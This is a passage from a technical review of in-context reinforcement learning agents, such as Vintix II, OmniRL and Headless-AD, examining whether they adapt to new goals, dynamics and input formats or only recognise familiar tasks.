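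SPARC's network maps an estimated code and the current observation directly to an action, so its success isn't evidence of search either. For an unfamiliar vehicle, the network probably estimates a code close to those of the familiar vehicles that handle most like it. A learned mapping can evidently generalize somewhat beyond its training values without planning.

### Whether success requires learning from history

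The observation-only agent drove 95% of the unfamiliar vehicles around Grand Valley without memory. Packer and colleagues' memoryless A2C agent succeeded in 77% of episodes when the physics varied. Neither agent could accumulate evidence about the dynamics, so either one way of acting suited most settings or the current observation revealed enough to choose a suitable action.

Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, developed a way to measure the second possibility. They call it predictive headroom. Let θ stand for the hidden setting, such as the wind, and let T_θ(s′ | s, a) be the probability of each next state under that setting. The headroom is

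I(θ; s′ | s, a) = E[ log T_θ(s′ | s, a) − log T̄(s′ | s, a) ]

where T̄ averages the possible settings, weighted by how often each one occurs among the agent's visits to state s with action a. The expectation runs over everything the agent encounters. In words, headroom is how much better one could predict the next state after learning θ, if one already knew the current state and action. If it is close to zero, inferring θ from history adds almost nothing to the prediction.

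For example, suppose a hidden wind always pushes an agent one cell to the left or one to the right along a corridor, with equal probability. If the agent's position gives no clue, learning the wind's direction provides log 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information (nats are the natural-logarithm version of bits). But the wind also affects where the agent ends up. If 95% of visits to a cell on the left happen under the left wind, a predictor that sees only the cell can already guess the direction, and learning it provides only 0.20 nats.

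Smirnov and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes of an agent pressing keys at random in a small grid world with a hidden wind. They calculated three quantities. The fixed reference compares the winds' effects across all positions and actions, weighted equally. The matched value compares them only where the agent went, still treating every wind as equally likely. The headroom also accounts for which winds were likely at each position. They repeated this in a grid where actions sometimes fail, and for a moving point pulled toward one of four hidden corners.

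| Environment | Fixed reference | Matched to visited states | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Failing actions | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Hidden attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In the wind grid, the dynamics differ greatly between settings, but only 0.077 nats remain hidden from a predictor given the current state. Most of the reduction comes from the agent's position, which tends to reveal the wind that brought it there. Winds that make episodes longer also contribute more steps, which may account for part of the reduction. When actions fail at random, headroom is also low, but because the settings hardly change what happens next, which leaves little to infer.

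Moving the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps, without changing the wind, raised the headroom from 0.078 to 0.411. Moving it every two steps raised the headroom to 0.723. The moves erase the evidence that has built up in the agent's position, but they also change which states the agent visits.

An agent that never learns from its history may therefore still solve a benchmark whose physics vary widely. The same doubt applies to Vintix, a multi-environment agent tested under changed gravity and viscosity. Without a comparison with a memoryless agent or a measure of headroom, a good score under altered physics may only show that the agent reacts sensibly to its current state.

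This objection is much weaker for the scrambled keys. An agent that presses keys at random wanders in the same way whatever their order, so its position gives no information about that order. On open floor, a key could have any of five effects, and the headroom is log 5, or about 1.6 nats. The correct key differs from one ordering to another, so a memoryless agent could not have matched the optimal policy every time. The Adaptive Agent's improvement also requires memory, because the world resets between trials and the scene at the start of a trial doesn't show what happened in the last one.

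Smirnov and colleagues did not train policies. They measured prediction under random actions, and a competent agent would visit different states, where the current observation might reveal more or less. They also note that an agent that plans or receives new goals may need predictions for states that are rare in the data. In the corridor, agents reach the cells on the right mostly when the wind blows rightward. If the wind blows leftward and the reward moves to the far right, an agent that guesses the wind from its position will be wrong near the reward, unlike one that has inferred the wind from its history.

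Changing the goal and the dynamics together would therefore be a stricter test than changing either alone. Packer et al. and Grooten et al. kept the goal fixed, and Lee et al. varied the goal and the keys in separate experiments. The Adaptive Agent's tasks vary both, but the agent is told its goal and does not have to infer it from rewards.

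## Experiments that change the observation or action space

The experiments so far tested agents on new goals and dynamics but kept the observation and action format used in training. Changing that format can make an agent fail even when the task stays the same.

The mildest change reorders the channels. A channel is one number in the observation, such as one sensor's reading. The agent still receives all the same information.

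A change in the number of channels is harder to handle because an ordinary network has a fixed set of input weights, with none for an extra sensor. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a common workaround for self-driving cars, which is to reserve a fixed number of input slots for surrounding vehicles. The policy cannot observe any vehicles beyond that number, and when there are fewer, some slots carry no useful information.

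The largest change is to give the agent a different kind of input, such as a camera image instead of coordinates. The agent then has to extract its position from thousands of pixel values before it can use what it learned about positions.

### Swapping two sensors

Suppose an agent moves along a row of eight cells and earns a reward for reaching a lamp. One sensor reports the agent's cell and the other reports the lamp's. In training, the agent's cell always came first, and the agent learned to move right if the second number was larger and left if it was smaller. After training, the two readings are swapped, so the lamp's cell comes first. The table shows the agent's first move when it is in cell 3 and the lamp is in cell 6.

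| Wiring | Observation | Action | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 6) | right | (4, 6) |
| Swapped | (6, 3) | left | (6, 2) |

With the swapped wiring, the agent walks to the left wall and keeps pushing against it, although neither the lamp nor the effects of its actions have changed.

The agent's first move gives it enough information to recover. When it moved left, the second number fell by one and the first stayed the same. The lamp doesn't move, so the second number must be the agent's own position. To work this out, the agent's context must include its action and the observations before and after it, but not a reward.

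As with swapped keys, the agent can be expected to use this evidence only if meta-training sometimes swapped the wires.

### Networks that do not depend on order

One solution is to design the network so that its output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that achieves this by processing the objects in a scene with a transformer and then averaging over them. Agents without such an encoder failed when the experimenters shuffled the objects. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) applies a similar idea to sensors in a moving fluid, and its policy can adapt to different sensor layouts.

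In the fluid-control system, the input includes each sensor's location. The numbers 3 and 6 in the lamp example have no such label, so a network that ignores their order and has no memory cannot tell which is the agent's position. A network has to identify them from how they change over time. A 2021 design by Tang and Ha, reused in *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics* (2026), gives each channel its own small network, which receives the channel's value and the agent's previous action. Together, these can help show what the channel measures.

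*Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) describes the symmetric learning agent (SymLA), an in-context reinforcement learner built on a related principle. SymLA replaces each weight in an ordinary network with a tiny recurrent network. These networks share the same weights, but each has its own memory, receives the reward and exchanges messages with the others. Adding a sensor or an action only requires more copies, and each copy has to learn its role from experience.

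Kirsch trained SymLA and an ordinary RL²-style recurrent agent on three classic control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. The two agents performed comparably when observations and actions were in their usual order. When Kirsch shuffled the observations and actions, the ordinary agent failed, while SymLA did as well as before. SymLA could also handle bandits with a different number of arms than it was trained on. After training on eight arms, it lost as much reward on 12-armed bandits as a version trained on 12 arms, but a version trained on only two arms did much worse on larger bandits.

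Kirsch also tested retargeting directly in a small grid world, where a heart gave a reward of 1 and a trap gave −1. The ordinary agent learned to collect hearts immediately. When Kirsch swapped the rewards, the ordinary agent kept collecting hearts and lost reward, but SymLA learned to collect traps. For SymLA, swapping the rewards is equivalent to swapping the input channels for hearts and traps, and its design treats those channels alike.

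The ordinary agent failed here even though the input format was familiar, because every training task had rewarded hearts and it never needed to learn to check which object was rewarded. The drawback of SymLA's flexibility is that even with the original rewards, it starts at close to zero reward and has to learn which object to collect.

### Random projections

Another approach keeps an ordinary network but varies the format during training. A random projection multiplies the observation by a matrix of random numbers:

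o′ = M · o

In the lamp example, M might have the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The observation (3, 6) then becomes (6.6, 1.2), and neither number is a position. If the agent moves right to cell 4, the input becomes (7.2, 0.4). Every move to the right changes the input by (0.6, −0.8), so the agent can learn from its own moves how its position affects the input.

A matrix of the right shape also converts observations of different lengths to one fixed length, so a single network can work with different numbers of sensors. Multi-environment agents such as Vintix and its successor, *Vintix II* (2026), use separate encoders for different formats instead.

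### Generally Learning Agents

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, combined random projections with a method similar to Algorithm Distillation. They produce what they call a Generally Learning Agent in five steps:

1. They run PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the training environment and save its experience as it improves.
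2. They keep only stretches of experience that are several PPO updates apart. Each stretch comes from a later policy than the one before, so a network that learns to continue the sequence may improve faster than PPO did.
3. They multiply the observations by one random matrix and the actions by another, which gives 64 observation numbers and 16 action numbers. Repeating this with new matrices turns one set of histories into many tasks.
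4. They train a transformer to predict the actions in these histories from the experience before them.
5. They freeze its weights and place it in an unseen environment with an empty context.

In the thesis, Kirsch trained a transformer only on projected versions of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Kirsch then tested it on Ant with a new projection and on three unseen environments: Reacher (in which a robot arm must reach a target), HalfCheetah, and Cartpole. The transformer's return rose with experience in all four environments.

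The transformer learned something useful in each environment and tended to need fewer steps than PPO, but it stopped improving at a much lower level. On HalfCheetah, Kirsch plots the transformer's returns on an axis from about −200 to −100, while the axis for the comparison with PPO extends to 2,000. On Cartpole, the corresponding axes extend to about 400 and 800.

In a presentation of *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch and colleagues labelled the tests on unseen environments "Early results!" and noted longer contexts and training dynamics beside them. The paper's abstract calls the agents "an important first step".

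By the definitions used here, Ant with a new projection is a within-family test, because training varied the projection. The other three environments are across-family tests. They change the robot, sensors, dynamics and reward together, so the results don't show how much each change contributed to the low scores.

Kirsch also reports a test that changed only the reward, in which Ant agents had to run forwards or backwards. An agent trained in one direction did not learn to run in the other. An agent trained in both usually adapted, but it sometimes misidentified the direction and kept running the wrong way. Kirsch suspects that the training method caused this. The direction becomes clear early in the training histories, so the network may learn to continue the movement it observes regardless of the rewards.

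### Other agents that accept inputs of different sizes

*Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker and colleagues, 2023) trained one agent by reinforcement learning on six simulated control tasks. Each episode began by drawing a task and new random projections of its observations and actions, so that the agent always received 12 observation numbers and output two action numbers. The agent had to infer the task from the rewards and from the dynamics, which the projections disguised.

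They then tested the frozen agent on five held-out tasks. It transferred well to some tasks with new rewards and dynamics but failed on pendulum swingup, in which the agent must swing a hanging pole upright. Lu and colleagues point out that this task's observation space, action space and reward dynamics were all unseen. The failure fits the general pattern, but we cannot tell which of these changes caused it.

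The choice of projections also matters. In *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Hayase, Collins and Inoue (2025) replaced independent random matrices with products of a few base matrices. For example, two base matrices give 256 different products of length eight. Products that begin with the same factors are related, and they argue that this encourages the network to learn representations suited to tasks with branching futures.

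They trained a recurrent agent on several memory tasks, held out one type of task, and gave the frozen agent 16 attempts at it in each test episode. The table gives returns averaged over ten training runs. The peak is the best test score at any point in training.

| Held-out task | Peak, standard | Peak, new method | Final, standard | Final, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless Cartpole | 2.90 | 4.08 | 2.10 | 3.63 |
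| Higher Lower | 0.18 | 2.13 | −1.84 | 0.65 |
| Minesweeper | −1.31 | −0.69 | −1.64 | −0.89 |
| Repeat First | −4.88 | −4.48 | −8.24 | −8.21 |
| Repeat Previous | −7.66 | −6.04 | −11.61 | −6.81 |

The new method did better on every task, though its final advantage on Repeat First was negligible. Hayase and colleagues used test scores to find the best product length for each task, which may exaggerate the method's benefit. The fall from peak to final score suggests that more training can make an agent worse at unfamiliar tasks. These results compare two kinds of projection but do not show how close either agent came to solving the held-out tasks.

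None of these projection experiments replaced numerical readings with camera images. Training on random projections would probably not prepare an agent for that change, because a linear projection only mixes the original readings, while the relation between a camera image and a robot's joint angles is much more complicated. With a common format such as text, the agent would not need to learn a new format, provided that someone can describe the environment in text.

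### Changing the set of actions

An ordinary Algorithm Distillation network has one output for each action, so it cannot choose from a larger set without a new output layer and more training. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) removed this layer in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*. Their network, Headless-AD, represents actions by random orthonormal vectors. Training uses new vectors at every step, so the network can't memorise which action a vector represents and has to learn each action's effect from its context.

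The input begins with a list of the vectors for all available actions. The network then outputs a vector â of its own. One way to select an action is to sample it with probability

P(a) = exp(â · v_a) / Σ exp(â · v_b), summing over all available actions b

where v_a is the vector for action a. An action is more likely to be chosen if its vector is close to the network's output. Adding an action means adding a vector to the list, and the weights stay the same.

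Sinii and colleagues trained the network on bandits with 4 to 20 arms and tested it with up to 50. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and Thompson sampling scores 1, it scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50. Without the list of available actions, its score with 50 arms fell to 0.55.

They also tested a version of Dark Room in which each action was a sequence of three moves. Five basic moves give 125 possible sequences. They trained on 50 of these and held out 75. Headless-AD kept its performance on held-out goals with the 75 unseen actions and with all 125. Its average success rate across all the action sets was 87%.

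Ordinary Algorithm Distillation did worse when Sinii and colleagues reordered its 50 actions or replaced them with 50 unseen ones. Training it on reordered actions did not help. Varying a factor during training therefore does not always prepare a model for changes in that factor, although it did for Lee and colleagues' scrambled keys. The two experiments differed in training method and in the number of possible orderings, which is 120 for five keys and about 3 × 10⁶⁴ for 50 actions.

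On open floor, the 125 sequences produce only 25 different displacements, so many unseen actions moved the agent to the same place as a trained one. Headless-AD had to discover which vector produced which movement, but it rarely encountered an entirely new movement. Headless-AD also handles only discrete actions, and the dimension of its vectors limits how many can be at right angles to one another.

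### Whether a format failure counts against search

A perfect planner would also fail when someone swaps the two sensors. Given the input (6, 3), it would conclude that it was in cell 6 and the lamp in cell 3, then plan the shortest route from cell 6 to cell 3. The plan would be correct for those positions, but it would lead the agent away from the lamp, which is actually in cell 6.

If only the format has changed, converting the new input back to the old format would restore the agent's previous performance, whether the agent used search, successor features or a stored policy. A failure caused only by the format is therefore not evidence for or against any of them. Wentworth's definition of retargetable search requires a broad range of goals, not of input formats.

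The failure shows that the agent cannot learn a new format from experience. An agent that pushes against a wall for hundreds of steps even after its first move revealed the new action mapping is not a general-purpose learner, even if it contains an excellent planner.

Success on these tasks isn't evidence of search either, because they require little planning. In the lamp example, an agent that has identified its sensors only has to compare two numbers. In the Headless-AD tests, the agent can try actions and repeat those that earn rewards.

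A more informative experiment would first have the agent learn the new format while pursuing a familiar goal, then change the reward within the same trial. If the agent mastered the familiar goal but failed after the reward changed, the failure could not be due to an inability to read the input. Adding obstacles that required an unfamiliar route would test whether the agent could plan in the new format.

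## Agents trained on many environment families

Agents may fail on new dynamics and formats because their training was too narrow. A network trained to control walking robots, mechanical hands and turbines might handle a new machine better than one trained only on a single grid. The Adaptive Agent trained on billions of tasks, but they all took place in one simulated world with one set of controls. More recent projects have trained a single network on environments with many formats, or on randomly generated environments.

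### Vintix

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained one transformer on 87 tasks from four collections, which they call domains. Eleven come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard problems include walking robots and pendulums. Another 45 come from Meta-World, where a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. Bi-DexHands supplies 15 tasks for a pair of dexterous hands, and Industrial-Benchmark supplies 16 that imitate the control of machines such as gas turbines.

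The training method was Algorithm Distillation, which needs records of an agent improving. Collecting such records for 87 tasks would be slow, so Polubarov and colleagues manufactured them. They took a policy that already performed the task well, the demonstrator, and mixed its actions with noise:

a = (1 − ε) · a_demonstrator + ε · u

Here u is a random action, and ε falls from 1 to 0 over the record. The behaviour goes from random to expert, so the record resembles a learning history even though no learning took place.

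Each group of tasks with the same format has its own encoder, a small network that converts observations, actions and rewards into vectors of a common size. It also has its own decoder, which converts the transformer's output back into actions. The transformer does not receive the task's identity. Polubarov and colleagues also normalised the observations and rescaled the rewards to make tasks harder to recognise from their raw numbers.

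They report demonstrator-normalised scores:

score = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_demonstrator − R_random)

A score of 0 matches random actions, 1 matches the demonstrator, and a negative score is worse than random. From a cold start on the training tasks, Vintix improved over successive episodes to about 0.97 on MuJoCo and 0.95 on Meta-World. A version trained only on expert behaviour levelled off at about 0.8. Another version trained without rewards learned more slowly on Meta-World and reached a lower score, so Vintix uses rewards on the training tasks.

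Vintix also performed nearly as well as the demonstrators when Polubarov and colleagues changed MuJoCo's gravity by 10% in either direction or raised its viscosity from 0 to 0.05 or 0.1, though it needed more episodes. These are across-family tests because gravity and viscosity never varied in training, but the changes are small. On Industrial-Benchmark, a setting that alters the machine's behaviour ranged from 0 to 75 in training. Vintix scored between 0.96 and 0.98 when extrapolating to values from 80 to 100.

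Matching the demonstrator under changed physics may be easier than it sounds. The follow-up paper, *Vintix II*, repeats the MuJoCo tests and reports the demonstrators' returns. The demonstrator for balancing a pendulum on a cart earns 1,000 under normal physics but only 222 under the altered physics. Apparently nobody retrained it for the change. If so, an agent could match it, and score 1, without adapting either.

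**New tasks.** Vintix did much worse on ten held-out tasks from Meta-World and Bi-DexHands. Polubarov and colleagues highlight two partial successes, 47% of the demonstrator's score on Door-Unlock and 31% on Door-Open-Inward. However, the average score for Door-Unlock in their table is only 0.21, with a spread of 0.26, so the 47% may come from an unusually good run. The agent scored above random on Door-Lock (0.35), Hand-Insert (0.19) and Door-Open-Outward (0.13). It was no better than random on Bin-Picking, about equal to random on Box-Close, worse on Hand-Kettle and far worse on Door-Close-Outward. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that Vintix cannot yet handle significantly new tasks, and note that even experiments on toy problems have used many more training tasks.

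### Vintix II and its two kinds of test

Vintix II is a larger agent from mostly the same team. It has 928 million weights and was trained on 209 tasks in ten domains. Six of the domains are new: Kinetix (two-dimensional physics puzzles), CityLearn (managing energy in houses), SinerGym (heating and cooling buildings), HumEnv (moving a simulated human body), MetaDrive (driving) and ControlGym (stabilising systems described by equations).

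The new agent is a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, so it learns to predict the demonstrator's action from a set of past interactions. The original version chose from a short list of actions, but a robot's joints need continuous values. A network that outputs the average of all good actions can fail badly. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average steers into it. Vintix II avoids this with flow matching. During training, it draws a random vector x₀, mixes it with the demonstrator's action a*, and learns the direction from one to the other:

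x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · a*

loss = ‖v(h, x_t, t) − (a* − x₀)‖²

The vector h is the transformer's summary of the context and the current observation, t runs from 0 to 1, and v is the learned direction. To act, the agent draws a new random vector and follows v until t reaches 1. Different starting vectors can lead to different actions, so one car can pass on the left and another on the right. Drawing a new vector each time also preserves the random sampling that the original method relies on for exploration.

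Each entry in the context contains an observation, an action and a reward but no next observation, and training shuffles the entries. The agent can therefore learn about an environment's dynamics only indirectly, for example from rewards or from speeds included in the observations. The team left out the next observation because including it made no difference to performance, which suggests that most of these tasks require little inference about dynamics. Smirnov and colleagues' measure of predictive headroom raises the same doubt about other benchmarks.

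The team tested the agent from cold starts and in prompted runs. In the prompted runs, the agent's context was a fixed record of 2,500 steps of a demonstrator performing the test task, so it could succeed by imitation. Only the cold starts test whether the agent can find out what to do by trial and error.

The table gives scores on held-out tasks. Cold-start scores are for individual tasks, as are prompted scores, except where the table gives one score for the whole domain.

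| Domain | What is new | Cold start | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark | Setting above the trained range | 1.0 on all five | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| MuJoCo | Gravity or viscosity | 1.0 on ten bodies, 0.8 on one | 1.0 on nine, 0.8 and 0.6 on two |
| MetaDrive | Road maps | 0.9 to 1.0 on four | 1.02 overall |
| CityLearn | Months of the year | 0.8 on all four | 0.78 overall |
| SinerGym | Mixed weather, after hot and cool | −0.1 to 1.2 on eleven, median 0.9 | 0.92 overall |
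| ControlGym | Systems of equations | 1.0, 1.0, −4.5 | 1.00 overall |
| HumEnv | Rewards, with the same body | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.1 |
| Kinetix | Puzzles | 1.0 on one, 0.0 to 0.4 on five | 1.0 on one, −0.1 to 0.4 on five |
| Meta-World | Manipulation tasks | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Bi-DexHands | Two-handed tasks | 0.3, 0.1, −1.0, −1.3 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, −1.2 |

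*Vintix II* presents the cold starts as equal to the prompted runs in eight of the ten domains, all except Meta-World and Bi-DexHands. In HumEnv and most of Kinetix, however, they are equal because both fail. The successes come mostly in domains where the test task closely resembles the training tasks, such as driving on another road or heating the same building in different weather.

HumEnv is the purest test of retargeting in the set because only the reward function changes between tasks, while the body, physics, observations and actions stay the same. The held-out tasks are a T-shaped pose, a rotation and the splits, and the agent scored 0.2 or less on each. The rotation is also listed as a training task, so it may not have been new. These low scores are weak evidence against a retargetable search process, because the agent also scored 0.5 or less on eight of its 12 HumEnv training tasks,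 and watching a demonstrator barely helped with the new ones. It may never have learned to control the body well enough to pursue any unfamiliar goal.

### Familiar formats

Vintix II had trained on tasks from all ten domains. For every held-out task, it already had an encoder and a decoder trained on other tasks with the same format, so it never had to infer what an input number meant or which output moved which joint.

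One held-out task, Hand-Over from Bi-DexHands, did have a new format, with observation and action sizes that match no training task. The agent has no encoder that accepts this input, so it could not attempt the task, and the team recorded a score of 0. They acknowledge that making such agents independent of input and output sizes is still an open problem, and that for now the agents cannot transfer to entirely unseen domains.

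The held-out tasks are therefore new members of familiar families, or small departures from them. Meta-World is harder to classify. Its tasks share a format, and training varied both the objects and the kind of reward. But a new manipulation task doesn't fall within a range the way a new goal position does, and 45 example tasks give a network little to interpolate between.

### Meta-World's two tests

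Meta-World has separate tests for new goals and new tasks. In ML1, the agent trains on many goal positions for one task, such as pushing a puck to a target, and is then tested on new positions. In ML45, it trains on 45 tasks and is tested on five others.

ML1 requires the goal to stay in place throughout a trial. Vintix II notes that the first Vintix broke this rule by moving the goal between episodes, as did REGENT, a rival agent that retrieves relevant demonstrations and acts on them. Vintix's score of 0.95 on Meta-World therefore isn't evidence that it can remember a goal it found in an earlier episode. It must have found each goal within the episode or read it from the observations.

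Vintix II kept the goal in place and used different goal positions for training and testing. From a cold start, the agent averaged 85% of the demonstrators' performance over the 45 training tasks, three points more than REGENT achieved with 100 expert episodes. This is a fairly strong within-family success, since Vintix II had trained on far fewer goal positions than REGENT.

The average combines very different results. The agent scored at least 0.9 on 24 tasks and at most 0.2 on nine, including Push-Back, Pick-Place and Soccer. When it received a demonstrator's record, its rounded score was at least 1.0 on all 45 tasks. The agent could therefore make the movements needed for those nine tasks but did not discover what to do by itself. The team also conclude that exploration is a weakness.

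The Vintix II paper does not state whether the observations include the goal's coordinates. If they do, the 85% would be evidence of goal-conditioned competence rather than of retargeting through rewards. A control that shuffled the rewards would settle this, but the paper reports none for Vintix II.

The agent's cold starts fall furthest behind its prompted runs on ML45. The team defend the low scores by citing Anand and colleagues (2021) and Grigsby and colleagues (2024), who argue that adapting to the ML45 test tasks is unrealistic without additional information. An agent that has never encountered a lock has no reason to try turning one, and it may do many other things before a reward leads it to do so.

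The prompted runs make it possible to check this defence task by task:

| Held-out task | Cold start | With a demonstrator's record |
|---|---|---|
| Door-Lock | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Door-Unlock | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Hand-Insert | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Bin-Picking | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Box-Close | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The defence fits the first three tasks well, since the agent could do them once it had the missing information. It does not explain Bin-Picking and Box-Close, where the agent did no better than random even with 25 expert episodes in its context.

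The rewards contain enough information for a conventional algorithm to learn each of these tasks, given a great deal of practice. Vintix II can hold only about 40 Meta-World episodes in its context, so the objection is really that 40 episodes are too few. That is plausible for an agent that explores at random. A more capable learner might use the rewards along the way to work out which object matters, and ML45 would then be a reasonable test of that learner.

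### High scores in the first episode

On the training tasks in Kinetix, ControlGym, MuJoCo and MetaDrive, Vintix II performs almost as well as the demonstrators in its first episode, which its developers interpret as a strong prior for those tasks. But an agent that starts near the maximum has little room to improve, so its score is weak evidence of whether it can learn from rewards.

In MuJoCo, the format of the observations and actions may identify the task. A half-cheetah has different sensors and joints from a swimmer, and nearly every body has its own encoder and decoder, so the network can store a separate policy for each body and use it immediately. This may also be why changing gravity by 10% hurt performance so little, since a good walking policy often tolerates a small change.

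Kinetix puzzles all have the same aim, to bring a green shape into contact with a blue one while avoiding red shapes. The team removed the colours from the observations so that the agent would have to infer the reward function from its context. The agent still did well immediately on the training puzzles, probably because it recognised them from the arrangement of their parts and recalled a policy for each. It could also have used the rewards within the first episode, which depend partly on the distance between the two target shapes. But the same kind of rewards were available on the held-out puzzles, where it scored 0.4 or less on five out of six. Recognition and recall explain both results more simply.

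The paper offers another kind of evidence that the agent updates its beliefs. The agent received 0, 10, 100 or 500 steps from a demonstrator as context, and 100 actions were sampled for the same observation at each length. The actions became more alike as the context grew. Posterior sampling would produce this pattern, but so would imitation, because a longer demonstration leaves less doubt about what the demonstrator would do. Repeating the experiment with random actions in the context, so that only the rewards indicate the task, would distinguish between the two explanations.

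### Training on random decision processes

In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a network called OmniRL on randomly generated decision processes instead of hand-built environments. Their program, AnyMDP, gives each process between 16 and 128 numbered states and five actions, and randomly chooses where each action leads and what reward it gives. State 17 in one task is unrelated to state 17 in the next, so the weights cannot store a map or a set of controls.

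Most randomly generated decision processes are too easy, because an agent acting at random soon reaches the best states. AnyMDP therefore puts the states in a hidden order and lets each step move only a few places along it. The most valuable states are at the far end, and random actions tend to lead back towards the start. Wang and colleagues prove that the chance of finding a randomly acting agent in a state falls exponentially with the state's place in the order. If the chance halved at every place, a state 20 places along would receive at most about one visit in a million steps. An agent therefore has to build on partial successes to reach the most valuable states.

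OmniRL was trained on 512,000 histories of 12,000 steps each. Seven kinds of policy, ranging from short-sighted to optimal, generated the actions. Because the program has a complete description of each process, it can calculate the optimal action at every step. OmniRL learned to predict that action from the history so far.

Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and tested OmniRL on standard environments it had not trained on. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a grid without stepping off a cliff. In FrozenLake, it crosses ice while avoiding holes, and in the slippery version it often moves in a direction it didn't choose. The pendulum task is to swing a hanging pole upright. The table compares OmniRL with two conventional algorithms that learned each environment from scratch, Q-learning (with a bonus for exploration) and PPO. Scores run from 0% for random actions to 100% for the optimal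 policy, and brackets show how many episodes each method needed to come within 1% of its best score.

| Environment | OmniRL | Q-learning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 100% (65) | 100% (35) | 95.9% (2,700) |
| FrozenLake | 99.8% (35) | 95.3% (3,700) | 96.8% (2,100) |
| FrozenLake, slippery | 79.5% (245) | 96.0% (10,000) | 95.6% (4,700) |
| Dark Room, 10 × 10 | 91.7% (100) | 89.0% (1,700) | 92.3% (570) |
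| Pendulum, normal gravity | 73.4% (165) | 90.2% (10,000) | 98.3% (930) |

OmniRL usually learned much faster than the conventional algorithms, but its final performance was well below theirs in the slippery and pendulum tasks. The Dark Room result is the most striking, because earlier in-context learners had trained on Dark Room itself. OmniRL had no experience of grids, so it had to discover which squares are next to each other, what each action does and where the goal is.

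OmniRL can also learn from a record of a random policy's behaviour. In the 10 × 10 Dark Room, the random policy's return was −15.07 and the optimal policy's was 0.22. With the random policy's record in its context, OmniRL averaged 0.09 over its first 20 episodes, which it could not have done by copying that policy.

The experimenters translated these environments into OmniRL's format, which allows at most 128 states and five actions. They divided the pendulum's continuous positions and speeds into 60 numbered cells and assigned spare action numbers to valid actions. They also found that OmniRL needed suitably shaped rewards. The original Dark Room never gives a negative reward, so they must have changed its reward function to get a return of −15.07. After translation, each environment resembled the training processes, with numbered states and a few actions. The tests therefore show that very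 broad training lets an agent learn unfamiliar dynamics and rewards together, but not that it can learn an unfamiliar format.

The training environments have to vary in the right way. Wang and colleagues trained a second copy of the network on Garnet, an older generator of random processes whose good states are easier to reach. This copy scored 75.6% in the 10 × 10 Dark Room, 31.3% on slippery FrozenLake and 0% on the pendulum.

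In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues varied how many different tasks the network trained on while keeping the amount of data constant. Each training set had 128,000 histories, generated from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 processes with 16 states. They then measured how far the network's prediction error fell as its context grew. A fall of 80% means that the error after some number of steps was one-fifth of the error with an empty context.

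| Training tasks | Largest fall, training tasks | Largest fall, new tasks | Steps to an 80% fall, training tasks | Steps to an 80% fall, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | 880 | not reached |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | not reached | not reached |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | at least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

When trained on 100 tasks, the network quickly identified which familiar task it was in but performed very poorly on new ones. When trained on 128,000, it took about six times as long to adapt to familiar tasks but did equally well on new ones. Wang and colleagues describe this as a change from recognising tasks to learning them, and the longer adaptation as a trade-off for generality. They also found that, with 10,000 tasks or fewer, training for too long made the network worse at new tasks while it continued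 to improve on familiar ones.

This is some of the best evidence that one training method can produce either kind of agent, depending on how varied its tasks are. With 209 tasks, Vintix II would fall at the recognition end of this scale. The comparison is loose, though, because robot tasks share structure that random processes lack, so fewer tasks might be enough. These figures also measure predictions on recorded histories, not rewards an agent earned.

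OmniRL's success rules out some simple mechanisms. Successor features stored in the weights would be useless, because the effects of actions differ in every task. A stored policy for each task would also be useless, at least with 128,000 tasks. The network must therefore calculate good actions from its context. It might plan over a map built from that context, or gradually update an estimate of each state's value, as Q-learning does. On new 16-state processes, OmniRL needed about 2,000 steps, while Q-learning needed 297,000. This efficiency is consistent with planning, but also with a learned way of updating values that is faster than Q-learning. Moving the reward after OmniRL had learned an environment would help distinguish the two mechanisms, since a planner could reuse its map immediately.

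### A kernel-based account of shared weights

In *One for All*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how a transformer with fixed weights could handle several tasks. They study policy evaluation, estimating how much reward a given policy will earn from each state. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms include this step, but it does not involve choosing actions.

A standard method starts with an estimate V(s) for each state and corrects it using the observed steps. Step j, from state s_j to s_{j+1} with reward r_j, reveals an error

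b_j = r_j + γ · V(s_{j+1}) − V(s_j)

In the kernel version, each error also corrects the estimates for similar states:

V_new(s) = V(s) + α · Σ_j b_j · κ(s_j, s)

where α sets the size of the correction and κ, the kernel, measures similarity. He and colleagues use κ(x, y) = exp(x · y / δ), where δ controls how sharply the kernel separates one state from another. A transformer's attention can compute the same kind of weighted sum. They prove that there are weights with which a transformer of L layers performs L of these corrections, whatever states and rewards are in its context.

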